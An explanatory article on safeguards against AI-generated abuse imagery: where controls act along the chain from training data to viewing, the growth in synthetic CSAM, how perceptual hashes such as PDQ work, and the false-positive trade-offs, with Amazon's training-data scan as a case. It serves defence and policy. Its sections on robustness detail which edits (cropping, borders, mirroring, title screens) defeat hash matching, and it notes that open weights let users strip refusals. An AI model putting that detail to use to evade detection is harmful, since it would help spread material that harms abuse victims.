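# Distribution controls and model safeguards against the misuse of generative AI

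## How harmful generated content is made and spread, and where it can be stopped

Generative AI models produce images, video, sound and text on request. Some people use them to make material that is illegal to own or that harms the person it shows, and two kinds of measures exist to stop this misuse. Distribution controls act on content when someone uploads, shares, hosts or searches for it, whatever tool made it. The best known is hash matching, in which a service computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture and checks it against a list of hashes of known abuse images. Platforms were matching hashes of photographs more than a decade before image generators reached the public. Model-level safeguards are built into the generative model or the service around it and aim to prevent the content from being generated. For example, a chatbot may be trained or configured to decline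 harmful requests.

Misuse means deliberately using a generative model for a harmful purpose. It does not include cases where a model gives bad advice to an honest user. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a taxonomy of misuse tactics from about 200 incidents involving images, text, audio and video, reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Hash matching applies to only part of that range, chiefly to three kinds of content.

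*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) defines AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child created or edited with AI, so the term covers wholly synthetic pictures as well as altered photographs. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. It includes deepfakes, which are camera images altered with AI, and the output of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. If the person is a child, the same picture is CSAM. Terrorist material is propaganda, attack footage or instruction that promotes or assists terrorist violence. Context matters more for terrorist material than for the other two, since a news programme may lawfully show the same clip that a recruiter posts as an advertisement.

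### Why a synthetic image still has victims

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view and assess CSAM and get it taken down, rejects the argument that a fully generated image of abuse harms nobody because no child was present. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, and the output often shows children whom the analysts already know. Sometimes analysts can tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. One survivor, whom IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders later trained models on images of her abuse and offered the model files for free download. Olivia is now in her twenties, and new pictures of her can still appear.

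IWF also describes how generated images hinder investigations. Police lose time working out whether a picture is a photograph, which may delay help for a child in danger, and a defendant can claim that genuine evidence was computer-generated.

The charity also claims that synthetic material raises the risk of contact abuse, but the evidence for this is weaker. IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. These answers cannot show that viewing the material caused the contact, and the survey predates the current image generators. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write only that AI CSAM "may" be a gateway to offending. IWF notes that there is also no evidence for the opposite theory, that AI CSAM gives offenders a safe substitute. Synthetic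 material harms people like Olivia whether or not it affects the risk of contact abuse.

The choice of controls depends a good deal on whether the harm lies in making an image or in spreading it. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) puts child abuse imagery in its own category because society treats making it as a harm in itself. As evidence, it cites the fact that this was the only category of faked likenesses for which some countries punished private storage and viewing. That is no longer quite true, because South Korea has since criminalised possessing and viewing sexually explicit deepfakes, as IWF reports. A US district court, meanwhile, has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI CSAM, though not its production. Where making the image is already the harm, even an accurate control at upload comes too late to prevent it.

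### The chain from training data to viewer

A harmful image passes through several hands before anyone sees it, and at nearly every stage somebody could step in.

| Stage | Who can intervene | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset compilers, model developers | Hash matching against known CSAM, classifiers, human review |
| Training | Model developers | Trained refusals, testing before release |
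| Release | Developers, sites that host models | Choice of hosted access or open weights, checks on listed models |
| Adaptation | Sites that host models, police | Removal of abusive add-ons, criminal law |
| Generation | The operator, if the model is hosted | Filters on requests and on outputs, account bans |
| First upload | Platforms, moderators, users | Classifiers, reports, human review |
| Re-sharing | Platforms, keepers of hash databases | Hash matching |
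| Viewing | Internet providers, search engines, police | Blocked addresses, delisting, prosecution |

**Training data.** An image generator learns from a large collection of captioned pictures which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. It then uses this to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a written request, the prompt. If the collection includes abuse images, the model learns from them directly. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recount that LAION-5B, a widely used set of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and that early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion learned from data that included at least some illegal material. The compilers corrected the dataset in 2024, but many older models trained on unfiltered data remain easy to obtain.

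Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, advises developers to compare training files with hashes of known CSAM and to add classifiers and manual review. A classifier is a trained model that judges an item from its content alone, so it can flag images missing from hash lists. Even if a dataset contains no CSAM, a model trained on both holiday photographs of children and adult pornography may be able to combine what it learned from each. Developers therefore also have to consider whether one model needs both kinds of lawful material.

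**Training.** Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the main built-in safeguard of language models. They normally test safeguards before release by attacking their own model, a practice called red teaming. But creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was illegal in the UK in every context, so companies could not directly test whether their models would produce it. Most relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Measures introduced in November 2025 are meant to let the government authorise a small number of organisations to test under strict conditions. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, argues that existing safety research makes assumptions that do not fit the legal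 and ethical limits on child safety work. It lists 15 open problems, from dataset curation to long-term maintenance.

**Release.** The developer's choice of how to release a model has the largest consequences for every later stage. People can use a hosted model only through its operator's service, so the operator can watch requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can run the model on their own machine and change it. Users can remove the filters around it, and further training can undo deeper safeguards, including refusals. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that no central authority can restrict a model's use once someone has downloaded it.

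IWF reports that offenders still prefer open models. Its analysts have seen dark-web forums advise members against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine for fear of surveillance and tracing, and some forums ban members who try them. This is decent evidence that monitoring deters people who value anonymity, but not that it deters a teenager using a nudify app on a classmate's photograph, who may not be thinking about tracing. Relying on open models also doesn't limit offenders much. IWF cites estimates that these models are several months behind commercial cloud systems and that the gap is narrowing.

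**Adaptation.** Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that has a similar effect without changing the original weights. Artists use adapters to keep a style or character consistent across images. The same technique can reproduce the likeness of a real child, and it needs only an ordinary home computer. On one dark-web forum that IWF analysts examined in December 2025, members could choose from 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors or influencers. Such files are small and work offline, so copies that people have already downloaded still work after a website removes the original.

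Sites that host models can refuse to list harmful ones, and governments can outlaw them. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the UK has made it illegal to adapt a model for making CSAM or to distribute such a model, with up to five years in prison for developing one.

**Generation.** On a hosted service, one filter can check the request before the model runs, and another can check the image before the user receives it. In November 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, treated these as separate techniques, alongside filtering training data, hashing confirmed images and recording where a file came from (provenance tracking). When the model runs on the user's own computer, the user decides whether to use any filter.

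**First upload.** When the maker first posts the image, hash matching will miss it because no list yet holds its hash. A classifier, a moderator or a user's report might catch it, and someone then has to confirm what it is. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, UK law treats an AI image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one, and the charity adds it to its lists of abusive web addresses and hashes. Cartoons and other non-photographic pictures go on a separate list.

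**Re-sharing.** One analyst's decision to list a picture can block later copies on every service that checks the list. Services use perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking pictures similar codes, so a slightly altered copy can still match. But a generator can make another picture in seconds, and that picture has to be discovered and assessed too. Some copies also spread where nobody checks, such as on forums whose owners welcome the material. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot compare it with a list on its own servers.

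**Viewing.** Internet providers can block listed addresses, and search engines can drop them from results. Platforms that sell advertising can also stop visits to sites with illegal images, even if they host none of the images themselves. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that members of the public clicked on advertisements on mainstream social media and found companion sites that offered explicit chats with simulated child characters, accompanied by criminal images.

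Government and industry bodies have begun to plan for the whole chain. AISI describes a "supply chain" and accepts that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially when people run open models locally. The protocol that Thorn (2025) wrote with AISI, published on 17 December 2025, covers stages from model training to content hosting and moderation. Asking every part of the chain to act is sensible, but it leaves open where extra money or engineering time would prevent the most misuse.

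### How much there is

IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of them fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. Still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, judging by IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. Several open video models were released in 2025, and analysts had the impression that makers were moving from stills to video, though IWF does not record this.

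Stills have since risen again. Analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, as Pandey reports. (The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the 4,586 in the charity's annual data; the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

AI-generated material is still a small share of what IWF handles. It made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. The share was higher for video, at about 5%, based on 3,443 AI videos and an overall total of 63,682 criminal videos that year.

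All these numbers count only what analysts found, so they depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. IWF (2026) warns in the summary of its annual report that its findings do not measure global prevalence. AISI mentions 3,512 AI images that IWF found on a single dark-web forum in one month, so the decision to search one forum can change a year's total by thousands. The counts may also be too low, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. As realism improves, they probably record more synthetic images as photographs. They also never see material that stays on private machines or in encrypted chats.

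Reports from children suggest a much larger problem. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries, cited by IWF, put the number of children who said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year at 1.2 million or more. That figure, presumably scaled up from a sample, counts children rather than files, so it can't be compared directly with the number of files. In the UK, Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes may have been made without AI.

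The total number of harmful images is unknown, so no one can say what fraction any control prevents. Researchers can still test a single control at its own point in the chain. They can examine how much of the harmful content reaching that point it stops, what burden it places on the people who run it and the people it wrongly flags, and how long it keeps working once offenders know about it.

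## How perceptual hash matching works

Two identical files always have the same hash. With a cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, changing a single pixel completely changes the hash. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, calls this the avalanche effect. Because of it, cryptographic hashes can reliably find exact copies of a known file but not near-copies. Near-copies are common, because converting a JPEG to a PNG, or sending it through an app that compresses pictures, changes the file but leaves the picture looking the same.

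A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, which is meant to let software recognise altered copies of known abuse images. When the software misses a copy, somebody has to look at the image again. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) put the number of these repeat viewings at hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement alone, an estimate they called conservative.

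### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Meta, then called Facebook, published the code of its perceptual hash, PDQ, in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) acknowledges a debt to an older algorithm, pHash. Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, and Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, describe the steps:

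1. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 pixels a side and keeps only the brightness of each pixel, discarding colour.
2. It blurs the result and shrinks it again to a grid of 64 × 64, whatever the shape of the original. That leaves 4,096 brightness values.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves describe where the large light and dark areas lie, and tight ripples describe texture and fine detail. Each pattern gets a number, positive or negative, for its strength.
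4. The program keeps the numbers for a 16 × 16 block of the coarsest patterns, 256 in all, and drops the rest.
5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for every number above the median and a 0 for every other.

The program mostly discards information that copying tends to change. JPEG compression mainly alters fine detail, which step 4 removes. Raising the contrast multiplies all the wave strengths by about the same factor, so the same ones stay above the median. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture, such as one of a blank wall, has too few features for its hash to be useful.

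Microsoft's PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and more than 70 companies have used it, according to Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*. It divides the picture into squares and measures how strong the edges are in each, producing a hash of 144 bytes (1,152 bits). PhotoDNA is the standard tool for finding CSAM, but outside researchers know less about it than about PDQ because Microsoft shares the code only under licence.

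Apple published some details of NeuralHash in 2021, when it planned to scan users' photos for known CSAM. NeuralHash keeps colour and resizes the picture to 360 × 360 pixels. A neural network then turns it into a list of numbers, and a final step compresses the list to 96 bits. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike. Twenning and colleagues point out that Apple did not train it to recognise abuse, so NeuralHash, like PDQ, can only compare pictures.

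### Hamming distance and the match threshold

To compare two hashes, software counts the positions in which they differ. This count is the Hamming distance. For two strings a and b of n bits each,

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

The 8-bit strings 10110010 and 10011010 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. The strings 10110010 and 00110101 differ in the first, sixth, seventh and eighth positions, so their distance is 4. Two unrelated strings differ in half their bits on average, so the average distance between the 256-bit hashes of unrelated pictures is 128.

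The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Dalins and colleagues used 30 bits, the figure that PDQ's developers recommended, while PyPI's *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, which documents a video method built on PDQ, gives 31 as an example. The difference hardly matters. Comparing with the median normally makes half the bits in every PDQ hash ones, and two strings with equally many ones always differ in an even number of places. (All three 8-bit strings above contain four ones.)

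In Cole's example, compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 of the 256 bits, shrinking it by 75% changed 10, adding noise to 40% of the pixels changed 14, and cropping it by 10 pixels changed 18. A different picture was 120 bits away. A threshold of 31 correctly matches the four altered copies and excludes the different picture.

With a higher threshold, a service catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Ofcom does not recommend a single setting, because how much a wrong flag matters depends on what happens after a picture is flagged.

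### Searching a long list

Software can look up a cryptographic hash quickly by sorting the list and going straight to where the hash would be. Sorting doesn't help with near matches, because two similar hashes may differ in their first bit and so be far apart in the list.

One solution is multi-index hashing, which Dalins and colleagues built into their search tool. Suppose the software cuts every 256-bit hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 places, at least one piece must contain no more than one difference, because two differences in every piece would make 32. The software therefore looks up each piece of the new hash in an index, along with the 16 variants that differ from it by one bit. That makes 16 × 17 = 272 lookups, and the software computes the full distance only for the hashes these lookups find. The search misses no match within the 31-bit limit,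 and if the bits were random, it would compute the full distance for about 0.4% of the list. In practice, Dalins and colleagues cut search time by about a third on a list of roughly 226,000 images, and the saving grew with the list.

Processors are now fast enough to search fairly long lists without the index. Docs.rs' *Crate yume_pdq* describes a program that hashes a picture and compares it with all 10 million hashes on a list in about 20 milliseconds of processor time. Such a list takes up 320 megabytes. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for the company's free matching software, sets targets of 10 million PDQ hashes on a single machine and 100 million across several, at less than ten US cents per 1,000 images scanned. If the software meets them, even a small platform could probably afford to check still images.

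### Why chance matches are commoner than coin flips suggest

Suppose each of the 256 bits were an independent coin flip. The probability that two unrelated pictures fall within 31 bits of each other would then be

P(d ≤ 31) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with a list of 10 million hashes would make 10¹⁶ comparisons daily. At this rate it would wait about 10²¹ days for its first false match.

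This figure holds only if the bits are independent. If they instead came in 64 groups of four, and the four bits in each group were always equal, two hashes would match whenever seven or fewer groups differed. The probability of that is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which would give the same platform roughly 400,000 false matches a day.

Real PDQ hashes are much less correlated than that on average. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs. The mean distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation was 8.2, against 8.0 for coin flips. But false matches come from the rare pairs far below the average, and those don't follow the coin-flip pattern. The closest pair was only 10 bits apart. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical bit for bit,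 so this may have been two versions of the same photograph, which ought to match. They also compared 12.5 million pairs from a compressed subset, where the closest pair was 64 bits apart. Coin flips would produce a pair that close about once in four quadrillion pairs.

Photographs resemble one another because people compose them in similar ways. Dalins and colleagues give the example of passport photos, which all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. In their tests, some bits in the hashes were 1 noticeably more often than others, particularly among abuse images. Shared decoration has a similar effect. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every picture, the average distance between the hashes of unrelated pictures fell from 50% of the bits to 48% with PDQ, and from 49% to 33% with a simpler algorithm called Blockhash. A service can't work out from the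 length of a hash how often real pictures will collide, so it has to measure its error rate on pictures like those its users post.

### Which edits a hash survives

McKeown and Buchanan also edited 250,000 of the Flickr photographs in seven ways and compared each edited copy with its original. The table gives the average share of hash bits that changed.

| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.8% |
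| Enlarging to 150% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Thumbnail of 96 × 96 pixels | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring left to right | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| (Unrelated pictures) | 50.0% | 49.7% |

For PDQ, a threshold of 31 bits is about 12% of the hash. Compressed and resized copies are well within that threshold. The average watermarked copy is also within it, but the distances vary so much that many watermarked copies will not match. Cropped and bordered copies nearly always exceed it, although a viewer would hardly notice the crop. The NeuralHash column needs a different threshold because its hash is shorter and unrelated pictures have closer hashes by chance. The closest hashes from two different photographs differed in just 5 of the 96 bits.

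Flickr photographs may not behave like abuse material, but Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classed as child exploitation material in ten Australian investigations. At a threshold of 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of file format, and in about 95% of cases the hash didn't change at all. It also matched nearly all thumbnails 256 pixels long and most of those 128 pixels long. Adding an opaque logo a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side made PDQ miss just over half of the images. Removing less than 5% of a picture could push the distance past the threshold, and after a crop of about 20% the hashes looked almost unrelated. Rotating a picture by more than about five degrees had a similar effect. Overall, the two studies agree closely.

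Neither study tested PhotoDNA, but Madden and colleagues report that earlier work found that it, too, resisted compression well but cropping poorly.

PDQ can still match a picture after quite large changes, as long as the rest of the picture stays in the same place in the frame. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) measured how well Hamming distance separates true copies from unrelated pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PDQ scored 1.000 when another image covered the top left quarter of each picture, but 0.527 when 25% was cropped from the top and left, which shifted everything else. NeuralHash did better on the crop (0.996) than on the covered quarter (0.844). A service that ran both would presumably catch copies that either one misses, but it would also have two sources of false matches.

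Mirroring can be fixed with less work. A left-to-right flip reverses the sign of every wave pattern that is lopsided about the vertical centre line and leaves the symmetrical ones unchanged. About half the patterns are lopsided, so about half the bits flip, and the hash looks like that of an unrelated picture. But the flipped bits lie in alternating lines of the 16 × 16 grid, so McKeown compared odd and even lines separately and used whichever set was closer. This raised PDQ's score on mirrored pictures from 0.515 to 1.000. The hashes stay the same, so a platform could adopt the method without recomputing its lists. An optimised version took about one and a half times as long as Hamming distance. The method did not help with cropping. It also brought unrelated pictures slightly closer together, so that they differed in about 45% of the bits, and a platform would need to choose a new threshold.

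As another remedy, PDQ's software can compute extra hashes for flipped and rotated versions of each picture. Dalins and colleagues tried these on cropped images and found that the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. Catching such copies would require a threshold of nearly 60 bits, which would slow searches and produce more false matches.

### Video

Matching works less well for video than for stills, which matters because AI-generated abuse videos are increasing so fast. Facebook released a video algorithm, TMK+PDQF, alongside PDQ. It samples 15 frames a second and runs PDQ on each one, but skips the final step of converting the numbers to bits. It then averages the results over the whole video to make a one-kilobyte summary, and computes a further 256 kilobytes of weighted averages that reflect how the picture changes over time. To compare two videos, software starts with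 the short summaries. If their similarity score is at least 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, it compares the longer records, which must also reach 0.7 for the videos to match.

Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos from the same investigations. It recognised the videos after changes to format, bitrate and size. Cutting five seconds from the start caused problems only for an extremely short video, but adding a five-second title screen lowered most videos' scores below the match threshold. The researchers had expected the title screen to matter less in longer videos, but their data were inconclusive.

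A later method, vPDQ, suits clips and compilations better. According to PyPI, it computes an ordinary PDQ hash for each sampled frame, for example one frame per second, and ignores the order of the frames. The operator decides what share of the frames must match. Suppose somebody hides a one-minute propaganda clip in a ten-minute compilation. If the operator requires 80% of the known clip to appear somewhere in the upload, vPDQ can find the clip even though nine-tenths of the upload is new.

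The drawback of vPDQ is that its hashes grow with the length of the video, and the software may have to compare every frame of an upload with every frame of every listed video. For this reason, Facebook left vPDQ out of the goals for its free matching software, except at very small scale. It included MD5, a cryptographic hash, for video instead. A small platform that installs the software as planned would recognise altered copies of a known photograph but only exact copies of a known video.

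### Likeness and content

All these methods measure how similar two pictures look and do not identify what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. A new synthetic image of a known victim, in another pose and another room, will not match any earlier picture of that child. An innocent photograph could match an abuse image if the light and dark areas fall in the same places. A hash also contains no information about why somebody posted a picture, so matching cannot distinguish news reports from propaganda.

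## False positives in hash matching

A false positive is harmless content that a detector flags as harmful. Hash matching can produce false positives in three ways. Two dissimilar pictures may have similar hashes by chance. The hash list may include a picture that doesn't belong on it. Or the picture may be correctly matched, but the person who uploaded it had a lawful or innocent reason. A stricter match threshold reduces chance matches, but it doesn't correct errors in the list or account for why someone uploaded a picture.

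Chance matches happen even when nobody tries to cause them. Ofcom, in its 2022 overview, reproduces two unedited photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection, that look nothing alike but have the same NeuralHash. (People can also create such pairs deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

Wrong entries in a hash list are harder to notice. Platforms normally receive only the hashes, and with CSAM it may be illegal for them to hold the original pictures, so they can't check what each hash stands for. Every exact copy of a wrongly listed picture matches at a distance of zero. Some lists include hashes of pictures that nobody has assessed. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a hash counts as verified only if someone had judged the image to be intimate image abuse by the time the hash was added to the database.

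Under the same code, services should seek the removal of wrong hashes. But a perceptual match with a harmless picture doesn't prove that the listed hash is wrong, because the picture may only resemble a correctly listed one. Ofcom therefore lets a service treat the listed hash as wrong on this evidence only if it reasonably believes that the picture's hash is identical to it. The ImageNet pair suggests that even this test could occasionally lead to the removal of a correct hash.

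404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Whichever detector found the images identified them correctly, and Google suspended his accounts. He couldn't get back into them for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation.

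According to EFF, a digital rights group, Facebook studied 150 accounts reported for alleged CSAM and found that 75% had sent images for "non-malicious" reasons, such as outrage or poor humour. The study concerned the senders' motives and doesn't show that a detector misidentified the images, though EFF presents it as evidence that scanning is inaccurate.

### Why rare content produces so many false flags

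Suppose a platform receives a billion uploads a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 10,000 in total. A detector with 90% recall (the share of harmful items it catches) finds 9,000 of them and misses 1,000.

Suppose also that the detector flags one in every million harmless uploads. Nearly all of the billion uploads are harmless, so it produces about 1,000 false flags a day. Moderators receive 10,000 flagged items, of which 9,000 are harmful, so precision, the share of flags that are right, is 90%. If the detector instead flags one harmless upload in 10,000, it still handles 99.99% of harmless uploads correctly, but it produces about 100,000 false flags, and precision falls to 9,000 / 109,000, or about 8%.

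In general, if p is the share of uploads that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-match rate (the share of harmless uploads that the detector flags),

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

Half of all flags are wrong when f is about equal to r × p, which in this example is 9 in a million. Precision also depends on what share of a platform's uploads is harmful. On a platform of the same size where only 1 in 10 million uploads is harmful, the better detector would find 90 of the 100 harmful items and still produce 1,000 false flags, so its precision would be about 8%.

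Claims about "accuracy" can obscure how many flags are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of the uploads in the first example. EFF quotes EU commissioner Ylva Johansson as saying that the scanners in a proposed EU law had accuracy rates "significantly above 90%", and concludes that scanning billions of messages would wrongly flag millions. That follows if she meant that up to a tenth of harmless messages trigger a flag, which could mean as many as 100 million false flags a day on a platform with a billion daily uploads. If she meant that more than nine in ten flags are right, the same platform would have fewer than 1,000 false flags a day.

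The false-match rate also grows with the size of the hash list. A service that checks each upload against 10 million hashes makes 10 million comparisons, any of which could produce a chance match. To flag only one harmless upload in a million, it needs a chance-match rate of about 1 in 10 trillion per comparison. Tests on random pairs of photographs, such as McKeown and Buchanan's, are far too small to measure such a rate.

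### Moving the threshold

The table uses the same platform, with invented error rates for three settings of the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-match rate | Harmful items missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 1 in 100 million | 2,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Medium | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Loose | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 100,000 | 9% |

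Moving from the strict setting to the medium one catches 1,000 more harmful items and adds 990 false flags, about one for each extra item caught. Moving from medium to loose catches another 500 but adds 99,000 false flags, roughly 200 for each extra item. The best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag.

Real hashes have a similar trade-off between catching altered pictures and flagging harmless ones. Catching cropped pictures with PDQ would take a threshold of nearly 60 bits, and the closest of the 12.5 million pairs that McKeown and Buchanan compared was only 64 bits apart. A platform with a list of 10 million hashes makes almost that many comparisons for every upload. If one comparison in a billion produced a chance match at 60 bits, the platform would flag 1% of harmless uploads, or 10 million pictures a day if it received a billion.

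### What companies and police have found

Published error rates for hash matching in real use are scarce. Ofcom's overview calls the risk of false positives "non-negligible" without giving a figure. EFF cites one small set of results from LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities over files that matched known CSAM. Manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 of these cases, or 41%.

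EFF concludes from this that the scans are inaccurate. But 44 wrong accounts in six months is a small number for a large network, and CSAM is presumably rare on a site for professional contacts. As the arithmetic shows, precision can be poor under those conditions even if the false-match rate is tiny. The figures also don't separate chance matches from bad list entries.

American companies have to report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises data that NCMEC gave Congress in March 2026. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged more than 80% of those inactionable, partly because the information "was not useful". NCMEC complained that Snapchat's reports of grooming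 and obscene messages gave too little detail about the chats. Its complaints did not concern hash matches.

An inactionable report isn't necessarily false. More than 90% of reports from xAI, the company behind Grok, were at first inactionable because they contained too little information about users. Some of NCMEC's other complaints concern wrong flags. It faulted Meta for failing to deal with false positives from an "adult classifier", a tool for spotting users who may be lying about their age, and said TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. None of this gives an error rate for hash matching, but Amazon's figures do.

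### Amazon's scan of AI training data

In 2025, before training AI models on pictures and videos from the public web, Amazon compared them with a database of known CSAM. It removed every match and reported it to NCMEC. In a letter to the committee's chairman, Amazon (2026) gave the total as 1,098,047 detections. People at the company later reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671 were false positives, so precision was 0.4%, about one-twentieth of the figure for the worse detector in the example above.

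Amazon says in its 2025 transparency report that it scanned "billions" of items, which allows a rough estimate of its false positive rate and of how common confirmed CSAM was. If it scanned 2 billion, it wrongly flagged about 1 item in 1,800, and confirmed CSAM made up about 1 in 460,000. If it scanned 10 billion, the rates were about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2.3 million. Amazon's matching was probably no better than the worse detector in the example, and the material it was looking for was rarer.

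An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The spokesperson did not say what the threshold was. This explanation suggests that the false positives were chance matches, though the published figures don't rule out some bad entries in the hash list.

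A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data. A developer loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless items from several billion, while a missed abuse image might end up in the training set. A loose threshold suits reporting less well, because someone else has to deal with each report. Amazon could have removed everything that matched at the loose setting and reported only what a person had confirmed. It already did something similar at Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, where people verify hash matches. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

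NCMEC could not use any of the 1.1 million reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting line, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from or who had shared it. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the files or their hashes. NCMEC's staff therefore couldn't check the matches, and police couldn't use even the 4,376 real ones. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

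The reports also misled the public about AI-generated material. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for many reasons. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and the press described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn points out that lawmakers cited the figures too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now lists Amazon's 1.1 million reports for all of 2025 separately from the roughly 400,000 others.

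Amazon has since retracted the false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images. By August 2026, people were also confirming detections from the public web before Amazon reported them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

### The medical photographs

Amazon's mistakes took up NCMEC's time but did not lead police to anyone, since the reports identified no suspects. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes two fathers who had a worse experience with Google in February 2021. In San Francisco, a man the newspaper calls Mark photographed an infection on his toddler's genitals, and the family sent pictures to a doctor at a nurse's request. In Houston, a man called Cassio took similar photographs for a paediatrician. Both men's phones automatically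 copied the pictures to Google, and Google disabled their accounts.

Google flagged the fathers' photographs with a classifier it developed in 2018 to recognise previously unseen abuse images, not by hash matching. The photographs were new, so no hash list contained them. A Google moderator would have looked at the flagged photographs before the company reported the fathers to NCMEC.

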